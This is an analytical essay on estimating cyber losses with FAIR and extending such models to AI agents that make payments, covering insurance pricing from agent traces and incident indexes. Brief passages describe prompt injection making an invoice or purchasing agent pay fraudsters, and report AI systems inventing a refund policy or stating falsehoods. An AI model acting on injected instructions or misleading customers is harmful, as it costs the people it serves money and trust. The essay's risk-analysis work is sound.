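Analysts can rely less on judgement if they have data on past losses. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) describes a study by RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky, who found that a typical breach cost about $200,000 and that most incidents cost the company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue. According to Carrier Management (2016), the study used 12,000 incidents compiled by the data company Advisen. The article contrasts the study's result with the Ponemon Institute's earlier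 estimate of $3.5 million per breach, which was based on a survey of 314 companies.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a later version of the Advisen data, with more than 150,000 incidents, most with no recorded loss. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses US insurance claims and bases its loss distribution on 24,873 of them. Cyentia Institute also looked at 2024 incidents that the monitoring service Feedly found, largely through media coverage.

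| Source | Where the losses come from | Median loss | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Incidents compiled by Advisen | About $200,000 | Not comparable: most losses were under 0.4% of revenue |
| Cyentia Institute | Public records, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | 5% above $32 million |
| Verizon | US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | 2.5% above $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute, using Feedly | Media coverage, 2024 | $28.5 million | 5% above $787 million |

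The highest median is more than 300 times the lowest, mainly because the sources collect different incidents. Journalists write about large breaches, while insurers also hear about small ones. The insurance figures leave out claims that paid nothing, which raises the median, but they also leave out uninsured costs and anything above the policy's limits, which lowers it. Verizon therefore describes them as a floor. The median claim was also higher for larger companies, at about $283,000 for those with revenues above $250 million and about $38,000 for those below $25 million.

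An analyst could therefore put the typical loss almost anywhere between $83,000 and $28.5 million and truthfully say the figure came from data. The claims are probably the best starting point for a small company because they include ordinary incidents that never make the news.

Past losses can also be a poor guide to future ones. Cyentia Institute found that the median loss among retailers fell from $6.5 million in 2008 to about $142,000 in 2024, while the median in professional services rose about 25-fold. A retailer still using the 2008 median in 2024 would have overestimated a typical loss about 46-fold. The 2024 median for all industries is also uncertain. Cyentia Institute's trend analysis puts it at $2.9 million, but its comparison with Feedly gives $950,000.

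### Heavy tails

Romanosky told NetDiligence (2015) that the average cost of a breach is very misleading, because a few breaches cost hundreds of millions of dollars while most companies lose very little. Suppose, for example, that out of 100 incidents, 90 cost $100,000 each, nine cost $1 million each and one costs $100 million. The median is $100,000, but the average is $1.18 million, and the largest incident makes up 85% of the total.

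An analyst who has seen only 50 such incidents has about a 60% chance of never having seen a $100 million loss. In that case, the average loss across the 50 would be around $180,000, less than a sixth of the true average, and the analyst would have no sign that anything was missing.

Real losses are similarly skewed. In Cyentia Institute's data for 2015 to 2024, the average loss was $14 million, about 23 times the median. Cyentia's earlier report, *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), found that the median loss among extreme incidents was $47 million and that five incidents cost at least $1 billion each. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the sample was the 103 largest incidents since 2015, and the five companies were Facebook, Experian, Equifax, Merck and FedEx. Those five losses total at least $5 billion, while the 51 smallest total at most $2.4 billion.

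This is a serious problem for FAIR, because the analyst's range stops at the 95th percentile. Suppose an analyst gives the right median, $603,000, and the right maximum, $32 million, and chooses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve. The average loss is then about $11 million, reasonably close to the $14 million in the data. In that distribution, about 78% of total losses come from the 5% of incidents above the maximum. If the analyst's software cuts the distribution off at the maximum, the average falls to about $2.6 million. The Open Group recommends a log-normal distribution for losses with a fat tail but doesn't require any particular one, so two analysts who use the same range can get expected losses that differ by a factor of four.

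Statisticians often model the largest losses separately from the rest. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) applied one such method, peaks over threshold, to cyber losses from a database of operational losses. The method fits one distribution to the losses above a high threshold, and the paper used it to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. This should describe the tail better, but it leaves few cases for estimating it. An earlier study from the same research group, *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015), extracted 994 cyber losses from such a database. If the top 5% count as extreme, the estimate of the tail depends on about 50 incidents.

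For some heavy-tailed distributions, the average is infinite. The average of past losses then keeps growing without limit as data accumulate, so an expected annual loss has no meaning. A real company's size and insurance limit what it can lose, but the estimate would then depend heavily on where the analyst put the limit.

### A forecast of large breaches

Most studies of cyber losses describe the past. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) also gives probabilities for future breaches, with sizes and dates, so its forecasts can be checked against what happened.

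The study used a public list of US data breaches since 2005 and measured their size by the number of personal records exposed, which was recorded for 2,253 of them. The sizes of malicious breaches, such as hacking, fitted a log-normal distribution with a median of about 3,100 records. Negligent breaches, such as lost laptops, had a median of 383. Neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased over the decade, despite many reports of alarming growth.

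Edwards and colleagues explained that heavy tails produce large swings by chance. Symantec, a security company, had reported that the number of exposed records rose by 493% from 2012 to 2013. One breach in that figure, first reported as 200 million records, later turned out to involve 3.1 million, which reduced the increase to 282%. In Edwards and colleagues' simulations, where the underlying risk stayed constant, an increase that large still occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. Similarly, a company that halves its risk could still have a much worse year afterwards.

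As a first check, Edwards and colleagues fitted the model to data up to September 2014 and simulated the following year. The actual number of exposed records fell within the model's 95% range. But only about 1% of simulations produced two breaches as large as that year's breaches at the insurer Anthem and the dating site Ashley Madison. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the researchers had already seen that year's data when they chose the model's form.

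The real forecast covered the three years from September 15, 2015:

| Size of breach | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million records | 99.3% | 100% |
| At least 10 million | 53.6% | 88.9% |
| At least 80 million | 9.8% | 25.7% |
| At least 130 million | 5.8% | 16.2% |

On September 22, 2016, a week after the one-year period ended, Yahoo acknowledged that attackers might have taken the login details of about 500 million customers, eWeek reported. That is nearly four times the largest breach size in the table. The model's central estimates imply about a 3% chance of a malicious breach of 500 million records within the three years, or slightly more allowing for their uncertainty. A year later, the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach affecting more than 140 million people. If very large breaches occur independently, a 16.2% chance of at least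 one breach of 130 million records implies about a 1.4% chance of two or more such breaches.

The forecast therefore seems to have underestimated the largest breaches, though this is based on only two events, and events with a 1.4% chance do sometimes happen. The correct predictions in the rest of the table are weak evidence that the forecast was accurate, because the Yahoo breach alone satisfied all four of the three-year forecasts. A model that assigned a 50% chance to every outcome would have predicted the 130 million breach better.

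It is unclear which assumption failed. Edwards and colleagues assumed that breach sizes follow a log-normal curve, although they had noticed that breaches above a million records didn't quite fit it. They also assumed that the pattern of the previous decade would continue, and warned that the forecast would become less accurate over time. Very large breaches may have become more common as companies accumulated more accounts.

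Their cost forecasts also depended heavily on the assumed cost per record. With a flat cost of $201 per record, they projected total losses of $8.9 billion to $179 billion over the three years. With a formula in which the cost per record falls as breaches get larger, the range was $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion. The flat rate would put the cost of the Yahoo breach at about $100 billion, more than the whole company was worth, while the other formula gives roughly $8.6 billion.

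The model came from data instead of expert ranges, so this was not a test of FAIR. It also covered a whole country, and a single company's task is easier in some ways. A company with 50,000 customer records can't have a breach of 500 million, so the size of its worst breach is limited. But it has far fewer than 2,253 past breaches to learn from.

### Checking FAIR against outcomes

A back-test of FAIR would need a large set of old estimates and a record of the losses that followed. The method in The Open Group's standard has five stages: defining the loss, estimating its frequency, estimating its magnitude, calculating the risk and modelling the effect of controls. None of them compares earlier estimates with later losses, so a company can follow the standard for years without finding out whether its estimates are accurate.

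Risk analyses that give probabilities can be tested by comparing many of them with what happened, just as anyone can check whether it rains on 30% of the days for which forecasters give a 30% chance of rain. The Open Group says that risk analyses "should not be considered predictions of the future", because they give probabilities and can't show whether a particular event will happen. This is a fair description of what one analysis can do.

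The standard's definition of accuracy is too weak for this purpose because it only requires the outcome to fall within the estimated range. Its example is a 10% to 20% chance of an earthquake that causes between $1,000 and $5 million of damage. A year without an earthquake is consistent with that estimate, but also with a 1% or 50% chance. The damage range is so wide that almost any earthquake would cause damage within it. A useful test would pool hundreds of estimates and reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones.

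Loss forecasts would be easiest to test on frequent, small losses. A large company can forecast how many laptops its employees will lose next year and check the answer twelve months later. If its 90% ranges for such losses contain the outcome only half the time, it has good reason to distrust its ranges for rare breaches. Accurate ranges for lost laptops wouldn't show that its ranges for breaches are accurate too, because an analyst who knows a lot about lost laptops may know very little about ransomware.

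### Accuracy and better decisions

Banks disagree about whether such modelling is worthwhile. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article from the financial news site Risk.net, reports that supporters of FAIR value it for helping banks decide which threats to deal with first. Critics say that its inputs are guesswork and that its results can be no more reliable. Rohan Amin, then JP Morgan's chief information security officer, called attempts to model the expected loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess".

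Supporters could accept that criticism and still defend FAIR. A manager who buys a security product without any analysis is also guessing how often attacks succeed and what they cost, but nobody can examine those guesses. FAIR requires analysts to write down their assumptions and the reasons for them. If two analysts disagree about the total, they can find which factor they disagree on.

The fraud example shows how this can help even when the estimates are poor. Suppose that phoning suppliers costs $20,000 a year in staff time and would prevent half of the losses. The calls pay for themselves if the expected annual loss is above $40,000, which requires a susceptibility above about 2.9%. If the analyst's range for susceptibility runs from 0.5% to 8%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $7,000 to $112,000, so the analyst can't tell whether the calls are worth the money. But the company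 now knows that it needs a better estimate of susceptibility, which it could get by sending its staff a few hundred realistic fake emails and counting how many lead to a changed bank account.

This is a good argument for using FAIR to organise a decision, but it doesn't show that its dollar figures are accurate. Clear assumptions can be wrong, and a precise figure may make managers more confident in them than they should be. The Open Group itself warns about modelling tools whose results look more precise than their inputs justify. The claim that FAIR improves decisions would also need its own evidence, such as a comparison of losses at similar companies that did and didn't adopt it.

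The distinction matters most when someone uses the figure without the discussion that produced it. A security team that knows its susceptibility estimate is weak can keep testing it, but a finance director who sees only "$28,000 a year" may use that number to set aside reserves or choose an insurance limit, which requires it to be roughly right.

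## Loss models for agents that use tools and make payments

An analyst can apply the same FAIR formulas to an AI agent as to fraud emails, but usually knows much less about the inputs when analyzing an agent. A company with ten years of fraud records can estimate how often its staff fall for a fake supplier, but a company that let an agent make payments only last month has no such records for the agent.

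### How agent scenarios fit into FAIR

*Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents*, an article from the FAIR Institute, a professional body that promotes the method, suggests where analysts could find information for each factor.

| FAIR factor | Suggested source | What the analyst still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | The agent's open weaknesses from a list by OWASP, plus reports of current attacks | How many attackers will try this on the company's agent in a year |
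| Susceptibility | A catalogue of attack techniques called MITRE ATLAS, and a list of safeguards from the data company Databricks | What share of the attempts will succeed |
| Loss magnitude | The records or money the agent can reach | How much an attacker would take, and what that would cost |

These sources help an analyst describe a scenario, but they don't supply the rates. The article estimates loss magnitude by multiplying 500,000 customer records by $150 each, which gives $75 million. The same flat-rate method would have put the cost of the Yahoo breach at about $100 billion.

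The article's main example is an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The FAIR Institute assumes that 0.5% of scans go wrong, through an invented finding or a prompt injection, and that each resulting email costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. It estimates an annual loss of $6 million to $12 million.

A 0.5% failure rate on 500 scans a day is 2.5 bad emails a day, but the article mistakenly uses 2.5 a week. Correcting this raises the number of bad emails from 130 to about 910 a year, and their cost at the lowest price per email from $6.5 million to about $46 million.

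The assumptions matter more than the slip. A supplier that receives a strange email may phone to ask about it. If only one bad email in 100 led to a legal dispute, the $46 million would fall to about $460,000. The FAIR Institute gives no data on this proportion or on the 0.5%.

The example also assumes the benefit of human approval. It has the annual loss falling from $12 million to less than $50,000 when a person sends each email, for controls that cost $80,000. Since the cheapest incident costs $50,000, fewer than one bad email a year can get past the reviewer. The reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of bad emails if there are 130 a year, or about 99.9% if there are 910. Someone who approves hundreds of routine emails a day may well do worse.

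The article ranks its two example agents sensibly. The second reads an internal customer database and produces a list of people for a marketing campaign, but it can't contact anyone and reads nothing from outside. The FAIR Institute estimates its loss at about $200,000 per incident. Almost any reasonable inputs would make this agent less risky than the one that emails suppliers, so the ranking doesn't depend on accurate estimates.

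Kovrr, a company that sells risk estimates, warns in its guide *what to require before trusting an agent risk figure* that most agent-specific failures have no base rate, meaning no record of how often they happen. It makes an exception for familiar mechanisms. For example, if an attacker takes over an agent with a stolen password, an analyst can use the rate for ordinary password theft.

Kovrr's *Benchmarking AI Risk When Peers Disclose Nothing* adds that severity is easier to compare between companies, because the cost of a failure depends on the business and not on the cause. This is mostly right for a stolen customer database, but less convincing for an agent that repeats the same wrong payment for weeks, because how the failure happens then affects its cost.

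The sample results in Kovrr's *Quantify AI Risk to Support Confident, Data-Driven Decisions*, a product page, look much more certain. They show 0.2448 loss events a year, an average annual loss of $2.9 million and a one-in-100-year loss of $108.5 million. Dividing the average annual loss by the event rate gives an average of about $12 million per event. One company would need decades of records to distinguish a rate of 0.2448 from a rate half that size, so the last three decimal places aren't useful.

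It can also be unclear what counts as a loss event. In *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, Wan applies FAIR-CAM, an extension of FAIR that models how security controls affect one another. Wan notes that there is no firm rule for when an agent's decision counts as a deviation, because it isn't enough that somebody disagrees with it. This problem is minor for payments to fraudsters, which are clearly losses, but serious for an agent that negotiates prices, since nobody knows what a better negotiator would have got.

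### The invoice agent with illustrative numbers

Suppose the invoice agent receives 20 malicious invoices a year, and 5% of them trick it into preparing a payment to a fraudster. Each successful fraud costs $20,000. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the agent pays without approval, the expected annual loss is:

20 × 5% × $20,000 = $20,000

If a clerk approves each payment and catches 90% of the frauds, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. Removing the clerk therefore raises the expected loss by $18,000 a year. The company could also limit what the agent can pay.

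| Arrangement | Frauds per year | Loss per fraud | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves each payment | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| No approval | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| No approval, $500 limit per payment, fraudster paid once | 1 | $500 | $500 |
| No approval, $500 limit per payment, fraudster paid 40 times | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| No approval, $1,500 limit in total for any new bank account | 1 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

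A limit on each payment does little to limit the total loss if the fraudster can get the agent to pay 40 times. A cumulative limit fixes this, provided that it doesn't reset too quickly. With a limit of $1,000 a day, a fraudster who goes unnoticed for 20 days can still take $20,000. The maximum loss is the limit for each period multiplied by the number of periods before somebody notices, so to calculate it the company needs to know how quickly it detects fraud.

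All of these figures depend on the assumed 5% susceptibility. Without approval, the expected annual loss is $400 if the true susceptibility is 0.1% and $40,000 if it is 10%. The experiments on agents don't narrow this range much. When a browser agent resisted attacks in all 129 test scenarios, the attacks' true success rate could have been as high as about 2.3%, which would mean a loss of $9,200 here. The attack that Rehberger designed for one coding agent worked at least 60% of the time, which would mean at least $240,000.

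A single average also hides the difference between mass emails and carefully planned attacks. Suppose 19 of the 20 invoices are mass-produced and each succeeds 0.5% of the time, while the other comes from an attacker who has studied the agent and succeeds 60% of the time. The expected loss is about $13,900, with 86% of it due to the skilled attacker. The company would then learn much more from estimating how many skilled attackers it will face than from testing the agent on another thousand mass emails.

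The estimate of the clerk's value has a similar weakness. The 90% should be the share of fraudulent invoices the clerk catches after they have fooled the agent. These are probably the more convincing frauds, and the clerk may also trust an invoice more because the agent has matched it to an order. If the clerk catches only half of them, the expected loss with approval is $10,000, and removing the clerk adds $10,000 instead of $18,000.

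Fraudsters may also send more malicious invoices once the agent can pay by itself. If they send 60 instead of 20, the loss without approval rises to $60,000. An analyst who changes only the approval step in the model would miss this increase.

Losses from mistakes have to be calculated separately. The two curves fitted to METR's results implied that an agent with a 27-hour time horizon would mishandle 13 or 44 of every 10,000 invoices. If the company processes 10,000 invoices a year and loses an average of $200 on each mistake, it would lose $2,600 or $8,800 a year. Mistakes could cost more than fraud if susceptibility is low, and much less if it is high.

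The model is better at ranking arrangements than at estimating their losses. Unapproved payments are riskier than approved ones for any susceptibility above zero, as long as the clerk catches some of the fraudulent payments. The model can also rank two safeguards without knowing the susceptibility. In the example, the $1,500 limit leaves 7.5% of the original loss and the clerk leaves 10%, so the limit is better whether fraudsters succeed 0.1% or 10% of the time. The ranking would reverse if the clerk caught 95% of fraudulent payments, and the company can measure the clerk's catch rate by adding fake invoices to the queue.

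But the company can't use a ranking alone to decide whether to keep the clerk. If the approval work costs $15,000 a year and the clerk catches 90%, approval pays for itself only when susceptibility is above about 4.2%. Plausible values for susceptibility range from well below this to well above it.

### Payment limits, proof of consent and reversal

Payment companies have built agent payment schemes that limit some of these losses. The schemes differ in who sets the limits, how a customer proves what the agent was allowed to do, and whether anyone can reverse a payment.

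Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The customer signs digital "mandates" that record what the agent may buy. If the customer is present, the signature covers the purchase and its price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the customer signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. AP2 works with different payment methods, so whether a payment can be reversed depends on the method.

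Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for agents in April 2025. These give the agent a token in place of the customer's card number, and the token's use can be restricted. Customers can also dispute card payments through the networks' existing process and may get their money back.

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, which lets a website request payment before providing data or a service. The agent typically pays in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value. The agent's wallet signs each payment, but the company using the agent has to set any overall budget in the wallet or the software around it. The payer generally can't reverse a transfer once the blockchain has recorded it, so a refund depends on the recipient.

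In FAIR terms, reversing payments reduces loss magnitude. If the company recovers 60% of stolen payments on average, the loss per fraud falls from $20,000 to $8,000, and the expected annual loss without approval also falls to $8,000. Recovery usually depends on noticing the fraud in time, so the company may recover less if nobody watches the agent.

Proof of consent mostly affects who pays for the loss. Suppose a company authorises its agent to spend up to $500 on office supplies, and a hidden instruction makes the agent buy $500 of worthless goods. The signature is genuine and the purchase is within the limit, so checking them wouldn't have stopped the fraud, though the record would help to settle a dispute.

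To estimate how often fraud occurs, an analyst needs the share of agent payments that are fraudulent. Dispute rates are an imperfect substitute because a payment method with no dispute process has no disputes, however much fraud occurs, and a company can't dispute fraud it hasn't noticed. Comparing dispute rates could therefore make the payment method with the weakest protection look the safest.

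### Pricing losses from an agent's actions

Insurers could try to estimate risk from traces, which are records of the actions an agent took during a task. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose this in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They argue that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and very costly in a financial one, so an insurer should price the combination of customer, task and trace instead of the model. Automation is worthwhile when its benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

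Their loss formula is, in words:

expected claim = probability of a claim × attribution × insurer's share × average loss between the deductible and the limit

Attribution measures, from 0 to 1, how well the logs would support a claim that the agent caused the loss. Suppose the invoice agent's policy has a $5,000 deductible, attribution is 1 and the insurer pays everything above the deductible. Each malicious invoice then has an expected claim of 5% × $15,000 = $750, or $15,000 a year for 20 invoices. If poor logs reduce attribution to 0.6, expected claims fall to $9,000 a year. The company's expected loss before insurance is still $20,000 a year, because the formula measures the insurer's costs and not the company's.

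Xu and colleagues estimate the probability of a claim by scoring each of the agent's actions on how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens and how clearly the logs tie it to the agent. A fully reversible action, such as only reading a file, scores zero regardless of the other factors. They combine the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions and convert the result into a probability.

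In one example, a coding agent takes ten actions to fix how a company's software handles dates. Eight score zero, an edit to the code scores 0.081, and a change to the live customer database scores 0.621. The database change raises the estimated probability of a loss from 5.9% to 22.6%, above the 15% threshold for stopping the agent. The final estimate is 22.1%, and with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

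A small change in method would alter this result. The example uses only the single riskiest action, whereas the paper's loss model averages the riskiest fifth, which would be two of the ten. Averaging those two would give a final probability of about 13% and an expected loss of about $3,800. The estimate would also have stayed below 15% at the database change, so the agent would have made the change without a review.

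### How much of the pricing result is built in

The paper's main result comes from 25,000 simulated tasks. When an insurer charged every customer the same price for the same product, the average pricing error was $17,700. When it used the traces and the customers' circumstances to set prices, the error fell 97%, to $569.

Much of this improvement follows from how the researchers built the simulation. They gave each task a hidden probability of failure, then created the risk scores of its actions by adding random noise to functions of that probability. The correct price was the hidden probability multiplied by the average loss for that type of task. The pricing method therefore used noisy information about the probability it estimated, while the flat price used no information about it. The estimated and hidden probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 would mean that they put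 the tasks in the same order.

Xu and colleagues point out that the pricing method was never given data on whether a task had failed. This rules out using the outcome directly, but the method could still do well because the scores came from the answer. The comparison also prices each task using the actions that the agent took during it, which an insurer may not have in time. An insurer that sets an annual premium in advance has only earlier traces, which are less useful if the company has since given the agent new tools.

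The simulation shows that a single price can work badly when customers differ. The average value at risk was lowest, at $2,000, for customers whose agents mostly look up information, and highest, at $250,000, for those with agents in financial operations. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and in a further simulation they left, which raised the price for those who stayed. An insurer could avoid some of this by asking customers what their agents do, without analysing any traces.

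The simulated insurer also needed more than accurate expected losses to stay solvent. Premiums covered claims and expenses in 4.5% of cases. Adding a large charge for the worst losses raised that to 79.8% but reduced the number of customers.

The researchers also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. They sent a run for review or isolated it whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of doing so. They intervened in 18.8% of runs, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%, to $3,069. Intervening whenever an agent used a tool on a fixed list of dangerous ones affected 25.7% of runs and left that average at $5,018.

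The study used rules to assign a dollar loss to each real trace, and it assumed how effective a review would be for each type of customer. It used essentially the same rules to choose which runs to review. The 72% is therefore a calculation of what reviews would save if the rules were right, and nobody observed the reviews preventing a loss.

An expert who checked 300 of the traces accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the loss is marked "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses, and they present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as final insurance rates.

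A test on 5,000 coding traces shows more clearly how well the risk score detects failed runs. The score's AUC was 0.637, which means it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 64% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached an AUC of 0.676, and a simple model based only on which tools the agent used reached 0.658.

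A score like this could help an insurer sort many runs, but it would often be wrong about an individual run. AUC and rank correlation are different measures, so 0.637 and 0.948 can't be compared directly. Still, the simulated traces were clearly far more informative than the real ones appear to be. The test on real traces also measured failure at coding tasks, which often means only that the task has to be tried again.

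The score may not transfer to other kinds of work either. Xu and colleagues found that coding agents tend to fail when they take risky actions, whereas customer-service agents can fail because a policy stops them from acting. More activity can therefore indicate higher risk in one job and lower risk in another, and an insurer would need outcomes from each type of work to know which applies. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a fixed role, restricted permissions and comparable records, which would include the invoice agent but not a general assistant with access to everything.

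### Pricing each action before it happens

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses an even smaller unit of pricing, the individual action. Before an agent does anything with an outside effect, a program compares the action with a safer alternative and sets aside money for the extra risk. If the remaining budget can't cover the action, the program substitutes the safer alternative or passes the decision to a person. For example, it might replace a large refund with a draft for a person to approve, or a database deletion with a note recording the proposed deletion.

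This is a more flexible version of a permission system, because the agent can do more when the company is willing to put more money at risk. It also lets the company limit several risky actions together. But a refund at or below a fixed cap counts as approved in advance and has a price of zero, so 40 refunds of $500 could go through without using any of the budget. The company would need a separate limit on total refunds. Supplier payments may get stricter treatment, since Chen refers to a person any action that commits the company to an outside party.

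Chen tested the idea on database changes, customer refunds, and retail and airline tasks. The budget needed to release half of the agents' requested authority differed by a factor of 22 between these settings, so a budget that works for one job may not work for another. In a live test with a real database, the system prevented losses for all three models at low budgets. This is a fairly weak test of the prices, because at a low budget the system refuses most risky actions whether or not it has priced them correctly. The models also differed in how often they proposed further actions after a refusal, which is a more useful finding because an insurer could measure this before offering cover.

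### From benchmark scores to attackers' success rates

The methods above need an estimate of how often attackers will try and succeed, which may change as criminals get better AI models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to estimate this from benchmark scores. They break a type of attack into four factors, much as FAIR does:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

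Researchers first estimate each factor for attackers without AI. They then show experts a benchmark task and ask what the factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. Repeating this with harder tasks gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to risk. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and a simulation combines the ranges.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had tried this on a single step, in which a criminal group creates malware and installs it at a large company. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The experts' average estimates were 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts answered every question. The experts disagreed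 widely, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete attack scenarios. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies by organised criminal groups. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also simulated experts by asking the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. The table shows the simulated experts' 90% ranges for the ransomware scenario, assuming attackers use the best models of October 2025.

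| Factor | Low end | High end | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $279,000 | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total annual harm | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

The top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. With a model that could solve every benchmark task, the range becomes $30 million to $2.9 billion, which mostly overlaps with the first range. The simulation is therefore only weak evidence of how much harm a better model adds.

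The ranges are probably still too narrow. The human experts estimated much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The ranges also describe uncertainty about the average, so they leave out much of the effect of rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

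Some evidence suggests that human reviewers pay attention to the inputs. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one security expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot a clearly wrong number. It doesn't show that the expert could tell a success rate of 2% from one of 6%, a difference that would triple the estimated harm.

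In one of the nine scenarios, which is close to the invoice example, an amateur criminal with a budget of up to $1,000 gets into a company's mailbox and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. The simulated experts estimated that the AI models of October 2025 increased the risk more in this scenario than in any other, partly because they help write personalised emails. But the two benchmarks consist of hacking tasks, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no benchmark for how well models deceive people.

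These studies cover criminals' use of AI, while the finance director is asking about the company's own use, but the two risks multiply. If better AI tools triple the number of malicious invoices from 20 to 60, the expected annual loss rises from $2,000 to $6,000 with the clerk and from $20,000 to $60,000 without the clerk. Removing the clerk then adds $54,000 a year instead of $18,000, even though the company's agent has not changed.

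In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are easier to test than words like "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, something is wrong with the model. But an estimate is harder to test when its range is wide. The estimate for small companies, for example, would be consistent with annual ransomware losses of either $20 million or $1 billion.

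## What incident and usage records show about deployed agents

Records of deployed agents could replace some of these guesses with counts. But a count of incidents means little unless we also know how much work the agents did. Twenty wrong payments would be an error rate of 2% for an agent that handled 1,000 invoices, but only 0.002% for one that handled a million.

Different denominators can also give different rankings. Suppose two companies let agents pay suppliers for a year:

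| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 10 |
| Payments | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong payments | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong payments per agent | 20 | 1 |
| Wrong payments per 10,000 payments | 2 | 10 |

Company A's incident rate per agent is 20 times company B's, but company B's rate per payment is five times company A's. Payments are the better denominator for mistakes, because an agent can make a mistake each time it pays. For prompt injection, a better denominator would be the number of documents from outsiders that the agent reads. Public records rarely include either number, so researchers have had to use rougher measures of activity.

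### Incidents per unit of use

In an appendix to their July 2026 report on insuring agents, Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They made one index of incidents and one of usage, both for 2023 to 2025. The indexes cover frontier AI in general, including chatbots and image generators as well as agents.

The incident index is the average of four series:

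- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on volunteers and media reports
- OpenAI's disclosures, which cover complaints under EU law, its own content moderation and its reports to a US child protection centre
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and of reports to the same centre
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which there were 173 in the three years

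The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users and daily messages, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models processed, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer measures. Before averaging the series, Trout and colleagues set each one to 1 in 2023, or started it in 2024 if they had no earlier data.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. In round numbers, incidents grew by 100% a year and usage by 350% a year. Growth of 350% means multiplying by 4.5, so over two years:

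incidents: 2 × 2 = 4

usage: 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20

incidents per unit of use: 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2

Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, while the total number of incidents quadrupled. A company whose experience matches the index should expect a fifth as many incidents if its AI use stayed the same across the two years, and four times as many if its use grew 20-fold.

Neither figure measures the cost of an incident. If the average loss per incident had risen fivefold, losses per unit of use would be the same as in 2023 (0.2 × 5 = 1), and total losses would be 20 times as high. Trout and colleagues don't measure average severity, but they see signs that the largest losses are growing. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and a solar company that sued Google in 2025 over false statements in Google's AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens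 of millions of dollars in contracts.

These cases are weak evidence about average severity, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even when the typical incident stays the same. If losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, quadrupling the number of incidents makes the largest loss about four times as large. Average severity could have risen much less than fivefold, or more than fivefold.

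### How far to trust the index

Trout and colleagues tested whether the result depends on any one source. When they removed each series in turn, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of its 2023 level, compared with 19.6% for the full index. They also removed every possible pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the remaining version, the incident index contained only the companies' own disclosures, and missing 2023 data explain at least part of the ratio's rise.

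This shows that the decline doesn't come from a single odd series, but all the series could share a flaw, such as missing what happens inside companies. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the company has little reason to tell a journalist, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would ban an account over it.

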